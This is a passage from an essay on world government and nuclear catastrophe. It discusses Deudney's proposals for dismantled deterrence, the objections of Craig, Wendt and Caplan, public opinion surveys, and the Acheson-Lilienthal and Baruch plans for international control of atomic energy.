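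Realists have often compared states to billiard balls, which can knock together without breaking, but Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs. Rather than a world state, which would be a bigger billiard ball, he would prefer an arrangement like an egg carton, which keeps the eggs apart.

A ballistic missile can reach almost any target in under an hour, and in the United States the president alone can order a launch. Deudney's proposals would put more time and more people between a decision to use nuclear weapons and an explosion.

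1. States would declare all their plutonium and enriched uranium, stop making plutonium and enrich less uranium. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of these materials. Both give off detectable radiation, and the whole world's stock would roughly fill a school gymnasium.

2. They would dismantle every deployed nuclear weapon. Each member would keep the means to rebuild some, in remote, heavily fortified sites with their own air defences. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor one another's.

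3. They would consider banning ballistic missiles altogether. Deudney points out that most nuclear arms control has really dealt with missiles and aircraft, and not with the warheads they carry.

4. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use a weapon. Members would change their constitutions in parallel to require this, and leaders who broke the rules could face prosecution.

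5. Laboratories would be open to foreign scientists, and states would publish the results of weapons tests, so that nobody could develop a new weapon in secret.

Deudney calls this lengthening the fuse. It would help most against false warnings, which deterrence cannot guard against. If a faulty computer reported an attack while the warheads were in pieces, there would be nothing to launch, and someone would discover the mistake long before anyone could reassemble them.

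Requiring several leaders to approve a launch also makes a mistaken one less likely. If one leader would wrongly approve a launch on one occasion in ten, three leaders judging independently would all do so on one occasion in a thousand. Their judgements would not be fully independent, however, if they all relied on the same faulty computer. The rule would also make justified retaliation less certain. If each leader would approve it nine times out of ten, all three would agree 73 per cent of the time. That is a small loss, since even a slight chance of nuclear retaliation should deter most attackers.

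The fortified sites also reduce the danger from Craig's hidden missiles. Suppose a cheat has ten missiles and its rival has thirty sites. Even if every missile destroyed a site, twenty would survive, and the rival could rebuild its weapons and strike back within weeks or months. The cheat would gain a head start but could not count on escaping retaliation. Deterrence would continue, though more slowly, without anyone holding a monopoly.

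But slower deterrence could also set off a race to rebuild. In a crisis, each government might suspect the other of starting. Whichever finished first could threaten the other's sites, so both would be tempted to begin early, much as European armies hurried to mobilise in 1914. Mutual monitoring would help, because rebuilding would be hard to conceal. Having many sites would also help, because a state that could survive being a month behind would not need to rush. The scheme depends more on monitoring and the number of sites than on any principle about sovereignty.

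Deudney also thinks a world authority need not look like an enlarged nation-state. In Craig's summary of Deudney's book *Bounding Power* (2007), a government of the whole earth would have no foreign enemies and so would need no foreign policy. Modern states keep large armies, guard secrets and concentrate command in a few hands partly because they must deal with other states. Without that pressure, the designers of a world authority could leave it almost unarmed.

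Deudney's union would therefore bar both its members and its own institutions from holding deployed nuclear weapons. It would also give members an explicit right to leave. A government that left could rebuild its arsenal, and the others would presumably rebuild theirs in response. The final penalty for breaking up the union would be a return to today's nuclear deterrence.

### American rule under another name?

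Craig's main objection is that the United States would be in charge. He thinks only the United States has the money, influence and armed force to set up Deudney's order and act against violators. Deudney and John Ikenberry had also called in 2012 for American power to promote the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig argues that Russia and China would see the proposed union as a *Pax Americana*, a peace kept by American supremacy, and would refuse to join.

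If any nuclear power refused to join, the members would keep their own weapons for protection. The union would then have foreign enemies, along with the armies, secrets and central command that go with them. Deudney's point about a government with no foreign enemies holds only once every nuclear power has joined.

Craig considers two ways of bringing Russia and China into a common authority. The West could wait for them to become liberal, but that might never happen, and waiting makes little sense if the danger is urgent. Or the United States could build such a large nuclear advantage that they had to give in. That would risk the war it was meant to prevent, and if it succeeded it would create an American world state. This is the Hobbesian route of conquest, which has had distinguished supporters. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Bertrand Russell once argued for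 war against the Soviet Union as the only way to achieve global government.

Deudney's best answer is in his article *Going Critical* (2019), which drops the emphasis on liberalism and American leadership. Jebari and Adler quote its proposal for an arms control body so important that "all states, even the most capable," would rely on it for their security. Under this proposal, Russia could join for the same reason as the United States, because its rivals' missiles would be dismantled too. Craig replied to an early version of this argument by asking whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the new body, and assumed it would not.

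Deudney's fuller 2024 plan makes that question less damaging. Each country would keep its own sites, and nobody would command a common arsenal. States would still argue about who appointed the inspectors, but controlling the inspectors matters less than controlling the world's only nuclear weapons.

Deudney also offers a historical case against the claim that illiberal powers will always refuse. Mikhail Gorbachev led the most heavily armed nuclear state, and he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons and greatly strengthen the United Nations. Ronald Reagan shared his dislike of the weapons, and the two governments agreed to large reductions. But Gorbachev was trying to liberalise the Soviet Union, both sides kept thousands of warheads, and much of what they achieved has not lasted. The United States withdrew from several of the main treaties. The episode shows that rivals can go a long way towards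 disarmament without a world state, but that they can also easily reverse it.

Russia and China would find other parts of the plan hard to accept, whoever was in charge. Open laboratories and courts able to try national leaders would threaten any government that depends on secrecy. Washington would not welcome them either, and the president would also have to share control over nuclear weapons. Deudney suggests that states without nuclear weapons could begin with teaching and ceremonies, then press the nuclear powers to join. He also proposes occasional nuclear explosions in some remote place, with the responsible leaders sitting as close as is safe. This seems unlikely to persuade a government that thinks its survival depends on its missiles.

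Universal nuclear disarmament would also disadvantage any state that relies on nuclear weapons to offset a neighbour's stronger conventional forces. Craig quotes Morgenthau's view that states compete in arms because they have competing claims to power, so they have to settle those claims before they can disarm. This applies to Deudney's union as much as to a world state.

Craig's question about who would be in charge is an even bigger problem for his own proposal. If Russia and China would not trust a body of inspectors, they would hardly trust one that held every nuclear weapon on earth. He answers that the great powers would have to compromise because they all recognize that anarchy threatens them. But powers able to agree on a world government could presumably agree on fortified sites and mutual inspection, which require much less of them. He also thought American supremacy offered an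 opportunity to create a new order, but by Mearsheimer's count that supremacy had ended before Craig's article appeared in 2018.

Craig is right that a union without Russia or China would not end the danger, but he does not show that only a monopoly could reassure them. Deterrence with dismantled weapons might also reassure them, if enough sites could survive an attack. Neither writer explains convincingly how the great powers would come to agree.

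### Is a world state inevitable?

Wendt thinks a world state will emerge whether or not anyone sets out to create one. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, though he puts a question mark after the figure and says his argument does not depend on it.

Wendt calls a world state "inevitable" in the sense that the international system develops towards one as a puppy develops into a dog. The puppy does not intend to become a dog, but it will unless it dies first. Wendt accepts that an asteroid, a plague or ecological collapse could interrupt the process. A nuclear war that killed everyone would presumably do the same, so his theory does not guarantee that humanity will survive long enough to unite.

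One force behind the process is military technology. States that fear each other compete to invent better weapons, which makes war more destructive and separate states less able to protect their people. Unlike many supporters of world government, Wendt does not think this is enough to produce a world state. Nuclear states may prefer to live with deterrence. Even if everyone would be safer under a common power, states may not trust each other enough to set one up.

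Wendt therefore adds the struggle for recognition, which he takes from the German philosopher Hegel (1770–1831). To recognise someone is to accept that they count and that you owe them reasons for how you treat them. People want this as well as safety, and some will die for it. A master can force a slave to show respect, but respect from someone he considers worthless does not satisfy him. The slave, meanwhile, will resist when he can. Wendt concludes that only equal, mutual recognition is stable. Once groups recognise one another, they also begin to think of themselves as a single "we", which a world state would need.

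He describes five stages.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last, according to Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, and each may conquer the others | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, though they still fight limited wars | Wars become more costly, and individuals do not want to die in them |
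| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend any member that is attacked | A member can still leave and rearm |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce all of this | He thinks it would last, barring a shock from outside |

The system can slip back or skip a stage, but Wendt expects any step backwards to be followed eventually by two steps forward.

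Kant's league comes close to the fourth stage. Wendt thinks it would be unstable because a sovereign state keeps the right to withdraw its recognition of others, and possibly to kill them. He doesn't consider recognition complete if it depends on someone else's goodwill.

This step is doubtful. Norway has no world state to protect it from Sweden, but Norwegians do not seem to feel unrecognised. Wendt can reply that they would be more secure if Sweden had permanently lost the right to attack. That may be true, but people put up with many small insecurities. To show that a league would be unstable, he must show that people would mind this one enough to give up their state's independence. Hegel himself expected the struggle between states to continue even after the struggle between individuals had ended in a state.

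The great powers have least to gain from the last step, and Wendt calls them arguably the greatest hurdle. He argues that dangerous weapons will spread to smaller states and armed groups, and that smaller states may combine into new great powers, so that refusing to recognise others would become more dangerous than accepting a common law. But a great power threatened in this way has other options, such as improving its defences or trying to stop the weapons from spreading. The United States has spent decades trying to prevent other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and has shown no sign of wanting to join them in a single state.

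Wendt's world state could also be looser than the name suggests. States could keep their own armies, as long as a common body could direct them against a threat. They would keep their cultures and most of their politics, and the world state would not need a single leader. A completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify. Such a state would be much closer to Deudney's union than to a global version of France. The main difference is that members could leave Deudney's union but not Wendt's state.

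In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether Wendt's theory leaves room for human choice. Wendt had already argued that people can affect how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it does. In a talk published by the World Government Research Network, Wendt (2015) said he still considered a world state inevitable.

### From 600,000 polities to 200

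For historical evidence, Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who estimated in 1978 that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. Today it has about 200. Wendt admits that counting states 3,000 years ago is difficult, but he considers the trend striking.

The past trend is too slow to support his timetable. A fall from 600,000 to 200 in 3,000 years means the number halved about every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 to one would take nearly 2,000 more years. To reach one within 200 years, the number would have to halve every 26 years, ten times as fast as before.

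More recently, the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some existing states joined late, but most of the increase came from colonies gaining independence and from the break-up of countries such as the Soviet Union. Wendt regards this as progress towards a world state. He argues that colonial subjects were fighting for recognition, and that only peoples who have won it can freely join something larger. He may be right, but his theory is hard to test because he treats both a fall and a rise in the number of states as steps towards unity.

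The trend is also weak evidence because much of it came about through conquest. Carneiro's *The Circumscription Theory* divides explanations of the first states into voluntary ones, in which villages agreed to give up their independence, and coercive ones. His own explanation is coercive. Where mountains, sea or desert left the losers of a war with nowhere to flee, they had to submit to the winners. Wendt accepts that conquest also explains much of the later consolidation. The long decline in the number of states is therefore mainly evidence for the Hobbesian route by conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far more dangerous because the losers of a great-power war might now be able to destroy the winners.

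Jebari and Adler report Mearsheimer's argument that a state can dominate its own region but not the globe, because armies have great difficulty crossing oceans to attack a distant great power. He calls this the "stopping power of water". They reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made oceans less of a barrier than they were for the British Empire. They are probably right about the oceans, but their reply does not address the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would deter an invasion of Russia or China even if oceans were no barrier.

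### Would it come in time?

Jebari and Adler do not claim to know what form a common authority will take. They define a "world system of governance" as one that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have accepted authority to settle their disputes, and make cooperation much easier. They find scholars in each of the three main schools of international relations who expect something like it.

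| School | What is supposed to drive the change | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Weapons from which no state can protect itself | Deudney's system of mutual restraint, or a world state |
| Constructivism, which explains states' behaviour by shared ideas | The struggle for recognition | Wendt's world state |
| Liberalism | Trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy | A union of states so closely connected that war is almost impossible |

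The agreement between rival schools is less impressive because the schools as a whole do not expect this outcome. The realists Mearsheimer and Waltz both expected anarchy to continue. Mearsheimer also argues that international institutions serve the interests of powerful states and cannot change them, which would undermine the liberal route. Jebari and Adler mention this objection but leave it to others to answer.

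The definition also obscures some of the disagreement. Liberals expect a close union of democracies to last, while Wendt thinks states will have to go beyond such a union because any member could leave it. Jebari and Adler say the difference matters little for the risk of extinction. If Craig is right, it matters a great deal, because disarmed members would soon leave a body that could not reassure them.

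The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even a world government would reduce the risk enough. As Jebari and Adler present his argument, governments protect their own citizens, and Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity, so a world government that cared about everyone would have roughly twenty times the American government's incentive to prevent extinction. If the danger is very high, that may not be enough. Jebari and Adler reply that a common authority would reduce the danger mainly by ending the rivalry that leads states to build such weapons, whatever its leaders cared about. This better explains how it would help, but it applies only to dangers that come from rivalry, and a common authority would do less about a laboratory accident in a world at peace.

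Jebari and Adler expect a common authority within a few centuries, if one is likely at all. They point to the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. But in that time no nuclear power let an outside body overrule it on its nuclear weapons. Their examples of stronger institutions include the International Criminal Court, which the United States, China and Russia have not joined. The liberal route also depends on democracy spreading, and autocracies now outnumber democracies.

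A few centuries may be too long to wait. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six, though this is a personal judgement and covers many dangers besides war. If the risk stayed the same in every later century, the chance of catastrophe before a common authority arrived would be 31 per cent over 200 years, 60 per cent over 500, and 97 per cent over the 2,000 years implied by the simple extension of Carneiro's trend.

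Partial measures, such as longer delays before weapons can be launched and better inspection, would reduce the risk even if they never led to a union. But Wendt relies on the spread of destructive weapons to small states and armed groups to push the great powers toward union, and that spread would make the wait more dangerous.

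## Could a world authority be worse than the danger it prevents?

An authority able to disarm the great powers would be the most powerful body in history. Critics fear that it would become a tyranny, that rivals would fight to control it, that its founders would use it against weaker peoples, and that it would end the variety that lets societies learn from one another's mistakes. These fears mostly concern a world state. They weaken if the authority has fewer powers, but it would then also be less able to disarm anyone.

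### A tyranny with no outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the most detailed case for fearing tyranny, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He is concerned with totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives, as Stalin's and Mao's did. Such governments can survive even when they govern very badly. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

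Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith largely because they could see that other countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until a rival can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would avoid both dangers, because its officials would have no foreign country to envy and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

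Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork.

Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, because one country might make a technological breakthrough and use it to subdue all the others. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. This disagreement matters because Caplan's figure of 0.1 per cent assumes that the number of countries does not fall, and governments cannot guarantee that just by refusing to unite. If conquest is a real possibility, a world that rejects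 a democratic union may be united by force instead.

*The Universal Republic*, by the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, asks whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable. He tried to measure the danger by applying statistical models of how democracies survive to an imaginary state with the population, economy and cultures of the whole world. According to his summary for Democracy Without Borders, democracy in that state would be about as likely to last as it has been, on average, in the countries that have had it at some point since 1900.

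This is good evidence against the idea that size and diversity alone would make a world democracy fail, which was part of Kant's worry about "soulless despotism". It is weaker evidence against Caplan, because every country in the historical record had neighbours. Many of those democracies also failed. Germany's collapsed in 1933, and democracy returned to western Germany only after foreign armies had defeated the Nazis, whereas a world state would have no foreign armies to do the same.

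### Fighting for control of the centre

The American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in rejecting world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his prediction that it would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife". The two dangers are connected, since a government that keeps putting down revolts by force comes to look like a despotism.

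Waltz warned of world civil war because groups would have strong reasons to fight for control of a world government. That government would have to be very strong to protect each member from all the others. The stronger it was, the more each group would stand to gain by controlling it, and the more each would have to fear from a rival's control. A party that loses a national election can usually expect to compete again. Parties that lost control of a world state would face Fearon's commitment problem inside the state, because they would have to trust the winners to let them compete again and would have no foreign ally to turn to if the winners refused.

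Limiting the centre's powers reduces the risk of civil war as well as tyranny, because it gives factions less reason to fight for control. Suppose a faction values control of the centre at 100 and would lose 5 by trying to seize it, whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5 per cent. If the centre decides so little that controlling it is worth only 10, the faction needs a chance above 50 per cent.

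Defenders of world government can point to India, which holds together more than a billion people with many languages and religions. But the United States divided power carefully and still fought a civil war within a century. Rebels in a world state would at least start without nuclear weapons, though they could get some if guards at the central arsenal joined them.

### Who would be in charge?

Postcolonial critics, who study the lasting effects of empire, doubt that the founding powers would write fair rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar B. S. Chimni argued in 2004 that a network of international institutions, including the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, already formed a "nascent global state". He thought it served powerful states and international business at the expense of poorer countries. Early plans for world government partly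 support this suspicion. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a "New Republic", dominated by Britain and America, with a mission to civilise everybody else.

Many former colonies won sovereignty only after 1945, and it is one of the few protections they have. The political theorist Adom Getachew wants to combine stronger sovereignty with regional federations and a fairer world economy.

Talk of human survival could also hide the interests of the powerful. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's proposal that security should mean the survival of humanity. Somebody would have to decide who speaks for humanity, what threatens it and which emergency measures are justified, and they fear that these decisions would fall to "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from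 risks, which may be distant and uncertain. An emergency declared against a risk could therefore continue indefinitely.

The founders of a world authority could reduce the danger Hobson and Corry describe by giving weaker peoples a real share of power. The present system gives them very little. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would harm people in countries that had no say in it, and a common authority might at least give them a vote.

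Weak and strong states would struggle to agree on voting rules. If votes followed population, China and India would together have more than a third of them and the United States about 4 per cent, which Washington would almost certainly refuse. If votes followed wealth or military strength, the authority would confirm the inequality that its critics complain about.

### One policy for everyone

Competition between governments also has everyday benefits. Caplan argues that it pushes them to treat people well, so as not to lose workers and capital, and that it shows which policies work because governments can try different ones. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving elsewhere. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks some cultures and religions need more separation than a global state would permit.

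Suppose each of ten equally large countries has a one-in-ten chance of adopting a ruinous policy. On average, this harms as many people as a single world government with a one-in-ten chance of imposing the policy on everyone. But if the ten countries decide independently, the chance that all of them adopt it is one in ten billion. In every other case, at least one country will be doing something better that the rest can copy. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed about 30 million people in China. When Deng Xiaoping came to power after Mao's death, he could look abroad for alternatives to Mao's economy.

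The comparison changes if one country's mistake harms everyone. If each of the ten countries has a one-in-ten chance of letting a deadly engineered virus escape, the chance that at least one of them will is 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single laboratory system with the same risk. Letting countries do things differently is therefore valuable in matters such as schools and taxes, where a failure mostly harms the country that made it, but dangerous in the handling of weapons that can kill people everywhere. That is a good reason to give a world authority control of those weapons and very little else.

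### What the safeguards cost

An authority with such a narrow mandate could work fairly well for nuclear weapons, because inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of facilities. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for because they need much less space. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Most people would presumably accept the search. But a body told to prevent a danger has reason to regulate everything that contributes to it. Caplan expects that a world environmental agency strong enough to meet its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

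Dividing the authority's powers would make it harder for one faction to seize them, but it would also give a cheating state more chances to avoid punishment. Suppose three separate bodies must approve any action against a state that is secretly rearming, and the state has a 30 per cent chance of blocking each one. All three would approve only 34 per cent of the time. In the arms-race game where cheating gains a state 1, the penalty would have to be nearly 3 to deter cheating, even if inspectors caught every violation.

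Subsidiarity is the principle that each decision belongs at the lowest level of government able to handle it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a similar arrangement, in which states would keep the final say in some areas and a world body would have it in others. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher who favours a world state, replies that sovereignty cannot be divided in this way. Somebody must decide which level a question belongs to, and he thinks states will fall back into a state of nature unless the central authority can enforce its answer.

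Tännsjö's claim is too strong as a general rule. Federal courts regularly settle such disputes without armies of their own, because governments usually obey them. But a great power ordered to give up its missiles would have much more reason to disobey.

Courts could also protect members against the authority itself, provided someone could enforce their rulings. Nobody could do so if the members had disarmed completely. But if members kept enough force to uphold a judgment against the authority, they could also use that force to defy the authority when it was in the right.

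A right to leave has a similar drawback, because a government planning an attack could use it as easily as one escaping tyranny. A long notice period would help. If a departing state had to accept inspectors for another year, and the other members needed only six months to rebuild their weapons, it would gain no head start by leaving. Leaving protects a member from tyranny only if it can defend itself afterwards, so a right to leave on these terms suits a union like Deudney's, whose members keep the means to rearm, much better than a world state with a monopoly of force. It would not protect individuals, who would still have nowhere else to go.

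### When would the gamble pay?

Rousseau thought that only a revolution could create a European federation, and that the federation might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages". Whether a world authority would do more harm than it prevents depends on how much risk it removes each year and how long it lasts.

Suppose founding the authority carries a one-off 20 per cent chance of disaster, double the figure in the earlier comparison with deterrence, and the authority then removes all risk of war. The chance of avoiding disaster is 80 per cent over any period. Without the authority, it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* years, where *p* is again the yearly risk of war. If *p* is 1 per cent, this chance falls to 80 per cent after about 22 years, and if *p* is 0.1 per cent, after about 223. In each case, the authority is safer over any longer period.

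If the authority removes only half the risk, the comparison is between 0.8(1 − *p*/2)ⁿ and (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the break-even time doubles.

The authority may also create a new risk. Caplan's 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny is about 0.03 per cent a year if spread evenly over a thousand years. The last two rows of the table add this to the remaining risk of war.

| What the authority does | Break-even at a 1% yearly risk of war | Break-even at 0.1% |
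|---|---|---|
| Removes all the risk of war | 22 years | 223 years |
| Removes half the risk | 44 years | 446 years |
| Removes all the risk but may become a tyranny | 23 years | 313 years |
| Removes half the risk and may become a tyranny | 47 years | About 1,050 years |

At the higher risk of war, the authority's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms within a lifetime in every row. At the lower risk, this takes much longer than a lifetime, and the possibility of tyranny matters much more.

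Waiting may be better than either choice. Suppose ten years of diplomacy would cut the risk that founding the authority leads to disaster from 20 to 10 per cent. If the risk of war in the meantime is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is 81 per cent, hardly better than the 80 per cent from acting at once. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance rises to 89 per cent. Governments should therefore take the time to make the founding safer unless war looks fairly likely.

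War and tyranny are not equally bad, though the table counts them as if they were. Extinction is final, whereas people living under a tyranny, or their descendants, might one day overthrow it. Caplan notes that even in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate, three-quarters of the population was still alive after three years. Yet he suggests that an eternity of totalitarian rule might be worse than extinction. Most possible nuclear wars would cause neither extinction nor eternal totalitarian rule.

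We can allow for this by asking how much worse than the war a tyranny would have to be to cancel the benefit of preventing the war. On Caplan's figures, and leaving the founding risk aside, it would have to be about 35 times worse if the authority removes a yearly risk of 1 per cent, but only three and a half times worse if it removes a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. A thousand years of totalitarian rule over billions of people could easily be that much worse than a war from which the world recovered in a few decades, but it is much harder to believe that it would be three and a half times worse than extinction.

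A tyranny might not even keep people safe. Caplan observes that subjects of totalitarian governments are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Still, Caplan does not consider tyranny the more pressing danger. He wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause.

### Would people accept a world government?

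Both supporters and opponents of world government have often assumed that the public would reject it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested this in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveying about 42,000 people in 17 countries that together hold 54 per cent of the world's population. They ran the main surveys online between 2018 and 2021.

They randomly assigned each person to read one version of the proposal. Some read about a world government with no further details. Others read that it would be democratic, with people worldwide represented through free and fair elections or in other ways. A third version gave it "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and left everything else to national governments. A fourth combined the democratic and limited versions. Because assignment was random, differences in support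 between the groups show the effect of the wording.

| Version of world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited | 69% | 72% |

Either safeguard alone raised support by almost 20 points when countries were weighted equally, but adding the second made little further difference. Only the 2021 survey included versions that mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic instead of the broader list of issues, and these had similar results.

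Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries rejected a world government described without details. The democratic and limited version won a majority everywhere except the United States. Support for this version ranged from 75 to 82 per cent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary. Among Mearsheimer's three great powers, it was about 71 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Russia and 45 per cent in the United States. Nearly a third of the American sample gave no answer, compared with 1 per cent or less in most countries.

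People in poorer, weaker and less free countries tended to be more favourable to world government. This is some evidence against the criticism that world government is a project of the strong, although Ghassim and Pauli described a democratic body, not one designed by great powers. The survey also covered only 17 countries, so the effects of wealth, power and freedom are hard to separate. China scores highest on their measure of national power, yet most Chinese respondents supported the idea.

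The answers probably overstate how firm this support is. The scale had no neutral option, and the 69 per cent support for the democratic and limited version includes 28 points from people who only "somewhat" supported it. The question did not mention taxes, lost votes or foreign inspectors. Public opinion in China and Russia may also have little influence on their governments, which do not depend on free elections.

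People do sometimes support international schemes that would cost them money. *Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025) describes experiments by Fabre and colleagues in the United States and four western European countries, on a global climate scheme that would be costly to all five. To check whether people were just giving the respectable answer, the researchers let respondents hide which items on a list they supported. They found no sign that people were doing so, and six in ten respondents preferred a political programme that included the scheme. But giving up some income is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over the country's nuclear weapons, which Ghassim and Pauli did not ask about.

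## What happened when governments tried to put the atomic bomb under a world authority?

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. By the end of the year the plan had failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The proposal is the closest governments have come to testing whether fear of catastrophe can make rival great powers pool sovereignty over a decisive weapon.

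### Early offers

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted talks on controlling the atomic bomb to begin before anyone had built one. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Bohr expected an arms race if they did not. He called for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how control would work. In September Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret. Soviet spies were already reporting on it, so the secrecy mainly meant that Stalin did not hear about it from his allies.

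Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, made a more definite proposal on 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima. He wanted the United States to consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly. The United States would stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised not to use any without the others' consent. President Truman told Stimson he agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence". But the US Department of Energy notes that when Truman addressed Congress on 3 October, he named Britain and Canada for the first talks and left out the Soviet Union. In polls that September, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations.

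In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers nevertheless agreed to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 and asked it for specific plans to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals.

### An authority that owned the mines

The State Department needed a proposal, so on 23 January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants, led by the public official David Lilienthal. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report, dated 16 March, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

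Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first tried to design an inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security". Much of the process is the same for making power-station fuel and making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question employees of every rank. Able scientists would not want this dreary work, and inspectors who did no research themselves could hardly look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

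Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed changing who could do the work. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It alone could mine them, enrich uranium, run the reactors that made plutonium, or study atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and could run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", meaning treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. (The present International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors but no such monopoly.)

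Any uranium mine run by a government would then be a violation, whatever the uranium was for, which would make warnings much clearer. Suppose governments run 50 plants, and each has a 5 per cent chance every year of wrongly raising suspicion. The chance of at least one false alarm a year is 92 per cent, and governments would soon stop reacting to alarms. If governments may not run such plants at all, inspectors only have to find out whether one exists. They might miss a small one, but Barnard and colleagues thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too big to hide.

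The Authority would have no substantial army, since its guards could not stop a host country from seizing a plant. Instead, it would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs to avoid falling behind. This was closer to Deudney's fortified sites than to Hobbes's sovereign, because each great power's safety would still have depended on its ability to respond in kind.

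The scheme had a technical flaw. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the kind of denaturing the consultants had in mind is not technically possible. Nationally run power stations would therefore have been more dangerous than the consultants assumed. Questions about denaturing arose as soon as the State Department published the report on 28 March. According to the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a group of leading atomic scientists met to reconsider how much safety denaturing gave.

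Barnard and colleagues also left two political questions open. They said the United States must stop making bombs at some stage, but not when. They required that warnings of a violation come early enough for other nations to act "alone or in concert", but did not say how to punish the violator.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority but answered both open questions in ways that made Soviet agreement less likely.

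Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with penalties set in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He warned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Because a veto in the Security Council could block a quick response, he insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to develop or use atomic weapons. Without the veto, even the great powers would have pooled sovereignty in this one matter.

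Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and punishments were in operation. Before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Barnard and colleagues had also put raw materials first, but Baruch made the American part of the bargain depend on more conditions. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

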